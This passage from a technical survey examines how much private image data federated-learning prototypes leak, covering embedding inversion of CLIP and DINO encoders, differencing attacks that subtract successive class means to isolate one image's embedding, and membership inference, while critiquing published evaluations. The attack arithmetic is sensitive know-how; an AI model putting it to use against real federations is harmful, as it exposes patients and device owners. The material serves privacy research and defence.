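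Their tests on the handwritten digits of MNIST also show that the label, which is 3.3 bits of information, is sometimes all an attacker needs to produce a convincing picture. Averaging all training images of the same digit gives a picture that looks quite like many individual examples, especially for 0, 1 and 7. An attack on digit prototypes can therefore yield convincing pictures without recovering anything private. On CIFAR-10, however, the average cat image does not resemble any particular cat.

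### Pooling, size and depth

The four-pixel encoder loses information by adding neighbouring pixels together, and real encoders do something similar near the end. A ResNet-18 turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, then averages over the 49 positions. Averaging keeps most of the information about what was in the picture but loses most of the information about where it was.

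In a vision transformer, the loss of information is even more abrupt. The common ViT-B/16 design cuts the image into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers, for a total of 150,528, exactly as many as the image has. The count drops to 768 only when the client keeps a single summary vector. A client that uploaded all the patch vectors could therefore reveal much more about the image than one that uploads a prototype.

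Vectors without a position can still hold a fair amount of information about an image. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) describes a decoder that rebuilds images from only DINOv2's four register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't belong to any patch. In the version used there, the four tokens total 3,072 numbers, six times the size of a typical prototype. The published examples include a heron among foliage and an obelisk against a blue sky, though the main ones were chosen after inspecting the outputs.

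Hwang and colleagues varied the size of the embedding using linear encoders. When the embedding was smaller than the image, the attackers' error rose as the embedding shrank. The error also rose when the embedding was as large as the image but had very uneven singular values, because a small amount of added noise obscured the weak directions.

Deeper encoders are generally harder to invert. On STL-10, the InvRE score of Xu and colleagues fell from 0.73 when the client ran one block to 0.47 when it ran three, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 0.56 to 0.54. Hwang and colleagues also found larger errors for deeper trained encoders, but their theoretical limit did not rise to match. They leave open whether the limit misses part of the effect of depth or their attacks were too weak for deep encoders.

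### What CLIP and DINO encoders keep

Training determines which features of an image the embedding reflects. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, computed an effective rank for the Jacobians of 26 encoders:

effective rank = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the largest singular values. Ten equal values give 10, and one dominant value gives a result close to 1. The method estimates only a limited number of singular values, so the results are useful for comparing encoders but don't count the directions that matter. Untrained networks scored about 31 on noise images, and training lowered the score of every encoder. On photographs, CLIP models scored 19 to 22, DINOv2 models 22 to 27, and encoders trained on class labels 14 to 19.

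Chung and Kim tested whether encoders represent how objects are arranged. They did not study inversion. One of their tests was to tell whether two images of simple shapes had the same layout in different colours. All the CLIP models performed at chance.

| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the Jacobian (Chung and Kim) | 20.8 | 26.8 |
| Same-layout test, chance 50% (Chung and Kim) | 50.0% | 75.0% |
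| Change at which the linear prediction fails, in grey levels (Szymkowiak and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.31 |

If a CLIP embedding barely reflects the layout, an image that matches it may contain the right objects in the wrong places. Its colours and style may also differ from the original's. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared pairs of images whose similarity CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, rated very differently. CLIP placed images together if they showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, even when the style differed. DINO was more sensitive to colour and less sensitive to orientation. An image that matches a DINO embedding should therefore reproduce the colours more accurately, but it might show the object turned.

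Reconstruction experiments also support this, though the evidence is thin. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes attempts to invert features from several layers of both kinds of encoder by optimisation. For CLIP, the results were unstable and often a single uniform colour. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), which uses encoder outputs to steer an image generator, a single DINOv2 patch vector seemed to carry more information than a single CLIP one. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) covers more encoders and reports better reconstructions from those with higher input resolution and those trained on vision tasks. All three studies concern richer outputs than one pooled vector, so they are better evidence for how encoders rank than for how much a prototype reveals.

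### When a match does look like the original

Some encoders make it much harder to match an embedding with a meaningless image. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attacker has altered, within a small limit, to cause the largest possible error. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one ResNet-50 this way and another normally. They then adjusted one photograph, without a smoothness penalty, until its embedding matched that of a second photograph.

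With the normal network, the result often still looked like the first photograph, as in the four-pixel case, where the starting point determines the answer. With the adversarially trained network, the result resembled the second photograph whatever the starting image, and also when they started from noise. They also could not get close to the target embedding while staying close to the starting image.

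Adversarial training makes the encoder less sensitive but not more linear. At the strongest setting, the predicted squared response to a random perturbation was about 1,700 times smaller, so faint static no longer moves the embedding far enough to produce a match. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear prediction failed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels however strong the training was.

This is a drawback for a federation because, if its public encoder is adversarially trained, a feature match is much better evidence of what the private image looked like.

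Inverting an ordinary encoder can still produce a meaningful image. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) inverted standard CLIP models without any generative training. They built the image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to the full 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers at once. They also shifted the image at random and added noise at every step, so that fragile patterns of static could not keep a high score. After 100 steps, the images looked natural and often kept the content and style of the original. Optimising the pixels directly on the same kind of model had produced the usual noise-like patterns.

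The CLIP embedding therefore contained more information about the picture than a plain attack could extract, which weakens the conclusion Zhang and colleagues drew from their unrecognisable images. An attacker on a federation has only one prototype from one encoder. Fort and Whitaker usually matched three CLIP models at once, but they report that a single model is enough. Some CLIP models gave poor results for no obvious reason.

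Neither experiment recovers an image in the strict sense. Engstrom and colleagues' matches share the target's main features but do not reproduce it exactly. When Fort and Whitaker ran their method four times from the same text description, they got images of four different volcanoes.

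## What difference does it make that a prototype averages many images?

If a client holds only one image of a class, the class prototype is that image's embedding, so averaging gives no protection. The encoder still discards most of the information in the image, but the private image is among those whose embeddings match the prototype exactly. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack on single-image prototypes.

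When a prototype averages two or more images, it usually doesn't match the embedding of any one of them, so an attacker who reconstructs an image from it is working toward the wrong target. How much this protects the client depends on how many images were averaged into the values the attacker obtains, which can be far fewer than the class contains.

### One target for several images

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers. A photograph of a cat on a sofa has the embedding (0, 2), a photograph of a cat in a garden has (2, 0), and the client uploads their mean, (1, 1). The attacker adjusts a synthetic image until its embedding is also (1, 1), which brings the loss to zero. Neither private photograph has that embedding. The synthetic image may look like static, or like a cat on a balcony that the client never photographed. A better image prior would make the cat on the balcony more likely than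 static, but that image still isn't one of the client's photographs.

The attacker could optimise two synthetic images together and require only that their embeddings average to (1, 1). Many pairs satisfy this, including (0, 2) with (2, 0), (0.5, 1.5) with (1.5, 0.5), and (1, 1) with itself. In general, n embeddings of length 512 contain 512n unknown numbers, and the prototype gives 512 equations. With ten images, the attacker has only a tenth of the equations needed to determine the embeddings, let alone the pixels.

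A simple model shows how quickly the private images fade into the class. Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *Covariances for Free*, treat a client's embeddings of a class as independent draws from one distribution, in which case the variance of their mean is 1/n of the variance of a single embedding. Let V be the average squared distance between an embedding and the true centre of the class. The expected squared distances from the prototype are then:

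| Class size | To one of the client's own images | To a new image of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 V |
| 2 | 0.5 V | 1.5 V |
| 10 | 0.9 V | 1.1 V |
| 100 | 0.99 V | 1.01 V |

When a prototype averages 10 images, a private image is only about 18% closer to it than an image of the same class from outside the client's data, and with 100 images the gap is 2%. An image that matches such a prototype is therefore about as close to other people's images of the class as to this client's.

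### What the average still gives away

Some attackers already have a photograph and only want to know whether it was among the client's images. Researchers call this membership inference, and in a hospital the answer can amount to a diagnosis. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out how well the best possible attacker can do with an exact mean. The answer depends on a leakage score:

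score = (1/n) · Σₖ (zₖ − μₖ)² / σₖ²

Here z is the embedding of the image, and μₖ and σₖ are the true mean and standard deviation of the class at position k. The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the image is for its class. For a typical image, each position adds about 1 to the sum, so with 512 positions the score is about 512/n.

If the attacker starts with even odds, the success rate is Φ(√score / 2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a typical image, this gives 87% at a class size of 100, 69% at 500 and 56% at 5,000, compared with 50% for guessing. An unusual image is easier to detect. If its squared distance is twice the typical value, the success rate at a class size of 100 rises to 95%.

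This is possible despite a gap of 2% because each position of the embedding provides a little evidence about whether the image is in the mean, and that evidence adds up over 512 positions. A real attack would probably achieve lower rates, because Azize and Basu assume that the positions vary independently, that n and the length of the embedding are large, and that the attacker knows the true mean and spread of the class.

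A server may be able to estimate the last two. FedCOF, a method by Goswami and colleagues, builds a classifier from the class means and counts that clients compute with a frozen pretrained encoder. The server also needs each class's covariance, which describes how the class's embeddings spread around their mean. Clients never send covariances, partly because these could expose their data, so the server estimates them from the scatter of the clients' means, scaled up by the class sizes. This gives the server an estimate of each class's spread across the federation, which is needed for a membership test.

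Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to recover images from MPFT, but they concede that membership inference may still succeed against it. Averaging may therefore hide what an image looks like while still letting an attacker learn that the client had it.

### How irreversible is averaging?

Tan and colleagues called averaging an irreversible process, and Kim and colleagues, citing them, repeated the phrase for ProtoFSSL. The claim is correct in a narrow sense for a single mean of two or more embeddings, because infinitely many sets of embeddings have the same mean. It is false for a class with only one image.

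Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can rebuild inputs from a network's activations for one or a few images. They propose that a client with very few labelled images of a class could withhold its prototype for that class, and argue that this doesn't harm training because such a prototype is unreliable anyway.

The advice is sensible, but they don't say how many images count as "very few". On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they gave each of 100 clients 490 unlabelled images and five labelled images per class. If five counts as very few, no client in those experiments should have shared prototypes, and the method would have had none to use. Such prototypes also seem useful, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose when each client received prototypes from more helpers. Clients would therefore lose the most by following the advice in the setting the method was designed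 for. In a federation of hospitals, the advice would also exclude prototypes of rare diseases, for which each hospital most needs the others.

The irreversibility claim also concerns a single average, and most federations run for many rounds. In ProtoFSSL the server has every active client's encoder, and the client computes its prototype from the same five images every time, so each upload gives the server new equations about the same images. Five CIFAR-10 images contain 15,360 pixel values, and one prototype supplies 512 equations. In one group of tests, Kim and colleagues ran 300 rounds with five of the 100 clients active in each, so a client uploaded about 15 times, for 7,680 equations per class. They also tried 30 active clients per round, which would supply as many equations as pixel values after about 100 rounds.

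Counting equations does not show that an attack would work. The encoder changes little from one round to the next, so many of the equations are nearly the same, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether anyone could solve them. Still, for small classes, averaging may not remove the information needed to reconstruct the images.

### Subtracting one average from another

If the encoder does not change at all, repeated uploads can expose a single image with no optimisation. Suppose a client uploads the mean of ten embeddings, then adds one image and uploads the mean of all eleven. Call the means m₁₀ and m₁₁ and the new image's embedding e. The ten old embeddings add up to 10 · m₁₀, and all eleven add up to 11 · m₁₁, so

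e = 11 · m₁₁ − 10 · m₁₀

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and a class prototype is m₁₀ = (1, 1) over 10 images and m₁₁ = (1.1, 0.95) after one more image is added. The added image's embedding is e = 11m₁₁ − 10m₁₀ = (12.1, 10.45) − (10, 10) = (2.1, 0.45). This subtraction is called a differencing attack. It gives the attacker the exact embedding of one private image, as if the class size had been 1, and the attacker can then run the usual inversion on it.

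If the client adds k images between uploads, the same subtraction gives the sum of their embeddings, and dividing by k gives their mean. The protection then depends on the number of new images, regardless of the number already there. Deleting an image is just as revealing as adding one. A hospital that removes a patient's scan at the patient's request and uploads a new prototype reveals the embedding of the removed scan. A rule that clients withhold prototypes of fewer than ten images doesn't prevent this, since both uploads in the example satisfy it.

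A large class does not protect the images much either, unless the client sends its numbers at low precision. Subtraction magnifies rounding errors by roughly 2n. At a class size of 1,000, the error with ordinary 32-bit numbers is only about a ten-thousandth of the value. With 16-bit numbers, it can be as large as the value itself.

The attack normally requires both class sizes, though not always. The formula can be rearranged as

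e = m₁₁ + 10 · (m₁₁ − m₁₀)

so the new embedding lies on the straight line that runs from the old mean through the new one, and the class size determines only how far along. If the client scales every embedding to length 1 before averaging, there is just one point beyond m₁₁ on that line with length 1. An attacker who knows that the client added one image can find the point without being told the count, and learns the count from it.

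The subtraction is even easier in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), where clients use a frozen encoder and send the sum of their embeddings for each class instead of the mean. The difference between two uploads is then the new embedding itself. Clients also send the class size and the sum of the embeddings' outer products, which are tables of the products of every pair of entries in an embedding.

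For a class of two images, with those tables, a single upload is enough to recover both embeddings. In the earlier example, (0, 2) and (2, 0) sum to (2, 2), and their outer products add up to a table with 4 in both diagonal cells and 0 elsewhere. Half the outer product of the sum is a table with 2 in every cell, and subtracting it leaves 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere. That is twice the outer product of (1, −1), so the two embeddings must be the mean, (1, 1), plus and minus (1, −1), which gives (2, 0) and (0, 2).

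The method guards against reconstruction with secure aggregation and differential privacy. A federation that used the same statistics without those protections would be badly exposed. The encoder also comes from a public autoencoder, whose decoder turns embeddings back into images.

### Which federations are open to differencing?

The attack works if the attacker can link two uploads from the same client and knows or can work out the class sizes, both uploads use the same encoder, and the data changed by only a few images between them. Published methods, as originally run, rarely meet all of these conditions.

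| Method | Server has class sizes | Same encoder at every upload | Data change between uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto | Yes | No | No |
| ReBaFL | Yes | No | No |
| FedCOF | Yes | Yes | Only one upload |
| MPFT, mean sampling | Not sent | Yes | Only one upload |

*Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents ReBaFL, a method for clients that have only a few classes each and often drop out. Like FedProto, it weights each client's prototype by its class size, so the server must have the counts. Clients in both methods retrain their encoders every round, which makes the subtraction inaccurate. Retraining also changes the ten old embeddings, so the attacker's result contains the new embedding plus the sum of those ten changes. If each old embedding changes by 0.05 at some position, the result is off by 0.5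 there. FedProto's clients hold about 100 images per class, so the same change would put the result off by 5.

Movements in different directions partly cancel, but FedProto's training pulls all of a client's embeddings of a class towards one global prototype, so the embeddings probably move in a common direction. In ReBaFL the clients also upload their model changes, so the server has the encoders from both rounds. It could run both encoders on public pictures of the same class and subtract the average movement. That estimate would have to be very accurate, because any error in it is multiplied by the class size, and ReBaFL's clients have 500 images in each of two classes. The server couldn't isolate an image this way in either experiment anyway, because the clients' data stay the same throughout.

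The methods with frozen encoders are safe from differencing only because each client uploads once in the published experiments, and an operator could easily change that. A hospital that acquires new scans every week has good reason to rerun a method that needs only one upload and little computation, and the second run would give an attacker the two means needed for differencing.

Secure aggregation makes differencing harder but doesn't rule it out. In *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026), clients send per-class sums and counts from a frozen encoder, and the server sees only the totals across clients, so it never sees how many images one client has. But if the federation runs twice and the only change in between is one image added by one client, the difference between the total sums is that image's embedding, although the server can't tell which client added it.

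### Clusters and samples

Some designs deliberately average fewer images per prototype. With MPFT's cluster sampling, a cluster centre averages about three images at a sampling rate of 0.3 and about ten at 0.1, whether the client has 100 images of the class or 10,000. Unlike with a single class mean, having more images therefore doesn't increase protection.

Clustering also groups similar images, so a centre lies closer to its members than the mean of the same number of randomly chosen images would. If three of the client's images show cats on sofas, their centre may well be near the embedding of a real image of a cat on a sofa. Inverting that centre could show what the three images have in common, which a mean over the whole class would blur.

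Random sampling uploads vectors from individual images without averaging them. At a rate of 0.3, each image has about a 30% chance of being exposed as if it were the only image in its class, and the client reveals nothing about the rest. The number of vectors also reveals the approximate class size. A client that uploads 30 vectors at this rate must have between 97 and 100 images of the class.

FedCOF can also reduce the number of images averaged in each mean. Its covariance estimate needs many means, so when a federation has few clients, Goswami and colleagues suggest that each client draw several random subsets of its images and send a mean for each. A client that splits 100 images into five equal subsets sends five means of 20 images. Averaging fewer images makes it easier to test whether a particular image was included in a mean.

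### When the class is one person

So far the harm has come from isolating one image. In some federations the average is itself the sensitive thing.

How much averaging protects privacy depends on what each class represents. *PROTEAN* (2025) presents a method for detecting network intrusions in which each class is a type of cyberattack. In its tests, an attacker could reconstruct only the averaged profile of an attack type at each participant, which is a fairly mild leak. In federated user verification, by contrast, devices jointly train a network to recognise their owners by face or voice. Each client's only class is its owner, so the averaged profile describes a person.

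Park and Yun (2024), in *FedHide*, simulated this with 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 collection, each with about 362 face photographs, and with 1,211 speakers from VoxCeleb1, each with about 122 recordings. Judged by class size, these people look well protected. But lighting, pose and expression differ from one photograph to the next, and averaging removes them, while whatever the photographs have in common remains. If the photographs vary independently, a mean over 362 of them reduces the variation about 19-fold. A larger class therefore hides each photograph better and gives a clearer likeness of the owner. (In *FedHide* the client doesn't compute a mean. It trains a vector to point in the same direction as the embeddings of all the owner's images, which should have a similar effect.)

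An attacker may not need to reconstruct an image to do harm. Comparing the prototype with the embeddings of public photographs could be enough to identify the person it represents. A verification system also accepts a face when its embedding is close enough to the stored vector, so an attacker who can feed images directly into the system could pass with a synthetic image that matches the prototype's features but looks like static.

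Earlier methods differ in who gets to see the prototype. Park and Yun describe three:

- In FedAwS, each client sends its true prototype to the server, which pushes the prototypes apart and does not pass them on to other clients.
- FedFace builds on FedAwS and has the same exposure. It also needs a well-trained model to start from.
- FedUV avoids the upload by giving each client a predefined code to use as its prototype. The drawback is that the codes take no account of which people resemble each other.

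FedHide shares a blend of the owner's prototype and those of similar people. Park and Yun warn that an attacker who watches many rounds might still recover the true prototype by solving linear equations, the same weakness that differencing exploits.

A class can also unintentionally contain images of only one person. For example, a hospital may have 40 scan slices from its only patient with a certain rare tumour. A rule that counts images would treat the prototype as an average over many cases, although it describes one patient.

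## What have published attacks on prototypes recovered?

None of the five published experiments described here recovered a recognisable private image from a prototype. Zhang and colleagues called the raw images unrecoverable. Salami, Buzzega and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes*, concluded that their prototypes preserve privacy. Wang and colleagues ran nearly the same attack as Zhang's team but reached the opposite conclusion, because they counted a feature match as a privacy breach.

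| Experiment | Encoder | Images behind each target | How the researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MPFT | CLIP | 1 | By eye | Unrecognisable |
| Wang and colleagues, FedProto | Small vision transformer with adapters | Not stated | Scores computed from embeddings | Nearly perfect feature match |
| Salami and colleagues, first test | ViT-B/16 | 1 | By eye | Class guessable at most |
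| Salami and colleagues, second test | ViT-B/16 | None (an artificial embedding) | By eye | Shapeless noise |
| Xu and colleagues, ReBaFL | Small convolutional network | Probably 500 | By eye | Nothing recognisable |
| *PROTEAN* | Small convolutional network | All of a client's records of the class | Distance to the class average | At most an average profile |

Both conclusions go further than the evidence. Three teams looked at a few pictures, and the other two calculated scores without comparing a reconstruction with any individual private image or record. Two of the papers also tested membership inference, which needs no reconstruction, and those attacks did clearly better than guessing when the classes were small.

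### Reconstructions judged by eye

Zhang's team built each client's prototype from a single image chosen at random. MPFT's three sampling methods all produce the same vector when there is only one image, so the test covers the most exposed prototype any of them can create. The attacker minimised only the mean squared error between the reconstructed image's embedding and the prototype, with no smoothness penalty or other image prior.

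An attack can produce an unrecognisable picture for at least two reasons. It may have found one of the many meaningless images that produce the target embedding, or it may never have matched that embedding, for instance because of a badly chosen learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report neither the learning rate nor the final loss, so readers can't tell which happened. The first explanation is more likely, because Wang's team matched embeddings almost perfectly within 10,000 steps, though with a different encoder.

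A million steps took nearly eight hours per image, which the MPFT paper counts as a further obstacle to large-scale attacks. At that speed, about 35 steps per second, 10,000 steps would take less than five minutes, and an attacker can also process many prototypes at once. The running time is an obstacle only if the attacker needs a million steps, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the later steps helped.

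The team also argues that if an attacker can't restore a single picture, an average of several pictures must be harder still. This is reasonable for recovering one particular picture, but it depends on the single-image result, which covers one attack on one picture per client. The main experiments had six clients. If the attack test used the same six, an attack that worked on 39% of images would still fail on all six about one time in twenty.

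The other two experiments judged by eye are earlier and weaker. Salami and colleagues built HGP, a method for federations in which new classes keep arriving. For each class, a client sends the mean and variance of its embeddings at each of the 768 positions. The server draws artificial embeddings from the distribution these define and uses them to retrain its classifier.

In the first test, the attacker already has a training image and its embedding, and trains a network to turn fixed noise into a picture with a matching embedding. Such a network usually acts as a mild image prior, since it produces smooth shapes more readily than static. The target was a photograph from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and the result let a viewer guess the class at most. Although an attacker who has the photograph doesn't need to reconstruct it, this is still a fair test of a prototype with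 a class size of 1.

In the second test, the attacker controls the server and has only the uploaded distribution. The attacker samples one artificial embedding from it and optimises noise to match that embedding, which produces a shapeless image. This could not have recovered anything private, because the target was sampled rather than computed from an image. It may not have been an embedding that a photograph could produce. Suppose a client has two images with embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 2). The mean is (1, 1) and the variance is 1 at each position. The distribution doesn't record that the two positions rise and fall together, so it makes (0, 2) as likely as (0, 0). An attacker would do better to invert the mean.

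The published pictures from these tests are one training image and two reconstructions. Salami's team acknowledge that the distributions may still reveal aggregate facts about a client's data, such as the demographics of a hospital's patients, and recommend adding differential privacy in such settings.

For ReBaFL, Xu and colleagues tried three attacks on CIFAR-10 prototypes, none of which produced recognisable content. Two used networks that rebuild an image from its embedding: the up-convolutional design of Dosovitskiy and Brox, and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and decompress images. The third was GRNN, an attack on gradients that the team adapted to prototypes.

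The encoder was very small by current standards, with three convolutional layers followed by a layer of 128 numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, or 24 for each number in the embedding, while a large photograph with a 512-number embedding has 294. By that ratio, inversion should have been fairly easy. However, clients in the main experiments held 500 images of each class. If the attacked prototypes averaged that many, the attack could at best have been expected to recover a generic picture of the class.

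Xu's team give three reasons for the failure: an embedding carries less information than a gradient, averaging hides individual images, and many non-linear layers are hard to invert. All three are plausible, but the experiment varied none of them, so it can't separate their effects. Repeating the attacks with one image per class would have isolated the effect of averaging.

### Scores that cannot detect image recovery

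Wang and colleagues attacked FedProto on three collections, each with four clients whose images come from different domains. Digits combines four sets of pictures of numerals, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Without added noise, the results were:

| | Office-Caltech | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the prototype | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
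| Nearest class prototype is the right one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fréchet distance to the real embeddings | 258 | 305 | 334 |

A cosine similarity of 0.9999 means the two vectors point within one degree of each other. The second row adds almost nothing to the first, because an image whose embedding nearly coincides with the dog prototype must be closer to that prototype than to the others, unless two prototypes are almost identical. The attacker also learns nothing new from the second row, because the client uploaded the prototype with the label "dog". In the four-pixel example, the flat grey image would have scored perfectly on both rows.

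The Fréchet distance compares two clouds of embeddings, one from the reconstructions and one from the real images of the class:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ are the centres of the two clouds and the Σ are their covariances. A lower distance is better for the attacker, but it would stay above zero even if every reconstruction's features matched the prototype exactly. The reconstructions would then have no spread, so Σ₁ would be zero and the distance would reduce to Tr(Σ₂), the spread of the real class. Much of the 258 on Office-Caltech may therefore reflect how varied the photographs are, and the lower value there doesn't mean that the attack worked better than on PACS.

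The paper prints no reconstructed images, so readers can't check the results by eye either. An appendix compares embeddings of 256, 512 and 1,024 numbers, but only on classification accuracy and membership inference, both with noise. It doesn't test whether longer embeddings are easier to invert.

Of the five experiments, only the one in *PROTEAN* compares reconstructions with private data outside the embedding space. The data are records of network traffic from industrial devices and a 5G test network, and the classes are types of cyberattack. The attacker is a semi-honest server that has each participant's model and prototypes. It searches for a record whose embedding matches the prototype, without a prior on real traffic.

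The researchers then measure the squared distance between this record and the average of all the participant's records of that class, and compare it with the distance for a random guess. Because the test uses the average, it can show that an attacker learned the typical profile of an attack type, but not whether the attacker recovered a particular record. The conclusion that the attack yields only class representatives is probably right for large classes, but this test can't establish it.

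The average is also more informative for traffic records than for photographs. Each position in a record has a fixed meaning, such as a duration or a packet count, so an average record is a readable description of the attack. If a participant has seen an attack type only once, the average is that record itself. Very small classes are likely, because the method aims to help with attack types that some participants have rarely or never seen.

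### What a failed attack proves

The failures provide some reassurance, since a curious operator who runs a standard inversion script on a CLIP prototype will probably not see a patient's scan. These failures are much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who puts in more effort.

The main reason is the image prior. Zhang's attacker had none, and Wang's had only a smoothness penalty, which discourages noise but doesn't favour a cat over a grey blur. When such an attack produces an unrecognisable image, the embedding may lack the private content, or it may contain that content and the search may have found a meaningless image that also matches the embedding. Fort and Whitaker's natural-looking inversions of ordinary CLIP models suggest that the search often fails in this way.

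A control would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers could run the same attack on a target known to be invertible, such as the output of an early layer or the embedding from an adversarially trained encoder. If the attack recovers images there but fails on the prototype, the failure is evidence about the prototype. If it fails on both, the attack is poor. None of the three teams that judged pictures by eye describes such a control.

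Showing the reconstructed images and reporting how closely their features match the prototype would also help. Zhang and colleagues show images but don't measure the match, and Wang and colleagues measure the match but don't show images. With both, a reader could tell whether an attack failed to match the prototype or matched it and still produced nothing recognisable.

Judging by eye can also overrate or underrate an attack. A sharp picture of a cat may look like a success even though the attacker already knew the class from the label, while a blurred one may look like a failure even though it reproduces the position and colour of one particular cat.

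A line-up would be a better test. Researchers would place the private image among nine others of the same class that the client never held, then ask which of the ten the reconstruction most resembles. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a clearly higher rate would mean that the reconstruction reflects that image in particular, even if it looks poor. The comparison must not use the encoder under attack. At a class size of 1, that encoder would pick the private image almost every time if the features matched almost perfectly, even if the reconstruction looked like static. Human judges, a pixel measure or an unrelated encoder would avoid this problem.

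A server can keep the prototypes it receives even after a client stops sending new ones, so an attack that fails today can be repeated later with a better image prior. A privacy claim based on a failed attack therefore needs some margin, and none of the five papers estimates that margin.

### Membership inference without reconstruction

The simplest membership test computes the embedding of a candidate photograph, measures its distance to the prototype, and predicts membership if the distance is below a threshold. It takes one run of the encoder, compared with thousands for an inversion.

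Wang and colleagues used this test. Salami and colleagues used three variants: cosine similarity, a Gaussian likelihood and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the uploaded variances. Both teams report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, and is 0.5 for guessing. They also report how many members the attacker identifies when at most 1% of non-members may be wrongly labelled as members.

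| Data | Images per prototype | AUC | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech (Wang and colleagues) | roughly 20 | 0.67 | 3.0% |
| Digits (Wang and colleagues) | not stated | 0.61 | 6.1% |
| PACS (Wang and colleagues) | roughly 100 | 0.56 | 1.9% |
| ImageNet-A (Salami and colleagues) | about 15 | 0.76–0.85 | 22–30% |
| EuroSAT (Salami and colleagues) | about 160 | 0.54–0.56 | 2.7–3.4% |
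| CIFAR-100 (Salami and colleagues) | not stated | 0.55–0.57 | 2.4–2.5% |

ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and EuroSAT contains satellite images. The paper on FedProto doesn't state its class sizes, so the rough figures above come from the sizes of the collections (2,533 images in Office-Caltech and 9,991 in PACS) and the 30% share that the clients trained on.

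Small classes leak more, as the arithmetic of averaging predicts. In the earlier model of averaging, where V measures the spread of the class, the gap between members and non-members in expected squared distance to the prototype is 2V/n. If the d positions of the embedding vary independently and equally, the squared distance also varies from image to image by about V · √(2/d), and the difference between two random images varies by 2V/√d. Dividing the gap by this gives

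AUC ≈ Φ(√d / n)

with Φ as in Azize and Basu's formula. For the best possible test, which they analysed, the same assumptions give Φ(√(d / 2n)). With 512 positions, the two formulas give:

| Class size | AUC of the distance test | AUC of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Positions in real embeddings are correlated, which lowers the values in both columns. For 768 positions, the first formula predicts 0.97 at a class size of 15, while the HGP attacks on ImageNet-A reached 0.85 at most. At a class size of 160, it predicts 0.57, close to the 0.54 to 0.56 measured on EuroSAT.

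The distance test is weak because an image's distance from a client's prototype depends both on whether the client used the image and on how typical the image is of its class. A typical cat photograph lies close to every client's cat prototype, whether or not that client used it. A better attack would first estimate the centre of the class, with help from the other clients' prototypes, and then check whether this client's prototype has moved from that centre towards the photograph. Neither team tried this, so AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67 probably understate what a server could achieve.

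The FedProto figures may overstate the leak from the prototype. The clients had trained their adapters on the member images, and training pulls the embeddings of those images together. Some members may therefore lie closer to the prototype because the encoder was trained on them rather than because they went into the average. An attacker benefits either way, but a federation with a frozen encoder would not have this additional leak.

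Wang's team also report two scores that are easy to misread. On Office-Caltech, the attacker's "advantage" (the share of members it identified minus the share of non-members it wrongly flagged) was 0.45, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79. But when the team added enough noise to lower the AUC to 0.51, about the same as guessing, the advantage was still 0.27 and the F1 score 0.73. The team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test images, which a real attacker couldn't do without already knowing which images were members. With few images, some threshold will look good by luck.

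The last column of the first membership table matters most for an attacker who wants to be sure. On ImageNet-A, members made up 23.5% of the candidates, so among 1,000 candidates the cosine test would correctly flag about 71 members and wrongly flag about 8 non-members. Roughly nine in ten flagged images would therefore be members. Salami and colleagues describe this result as a practical defence because the attacker misses at least 70% of members. On EuroSAT, which has larger classes, about seven in ten flagged images would be non-members. The ImageNet-A figure is imprecise because each prototype had only about 50 non-members to test against, and a 1% false positive rate on 50 images is less than one image.

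A leak can also be severe even when the AUC is modest. Suppose a client uses MPFT's random sampling at a rate of 0.3, so it uploads the embeddings of 30 of its 100 images of a class. The encoder is public and frozen, so anyone who has one of those 30 images can compute its embedding and find the identical vector among the uploads. If the other 70 images are undetectable, the AUC is 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 on Office-Caltech. But the attacker still identifies 30% of the members with near certainty and no false positives.

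## Does a generative model or a trained decoder help the attacker?

Most of the attacks described so far used little more than a smoothness penalty to keep their images realistic, so they could match a prototype with an unrealistic image. An attacker can avoid this by using a model trained on real images. They can search only among the images that a generative model can produce, or train a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images. Both methods produce more convincing images, which on some targets come close to the private image, but they also fill gaps with details that the private image never contained.

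### Searching only among realistic images

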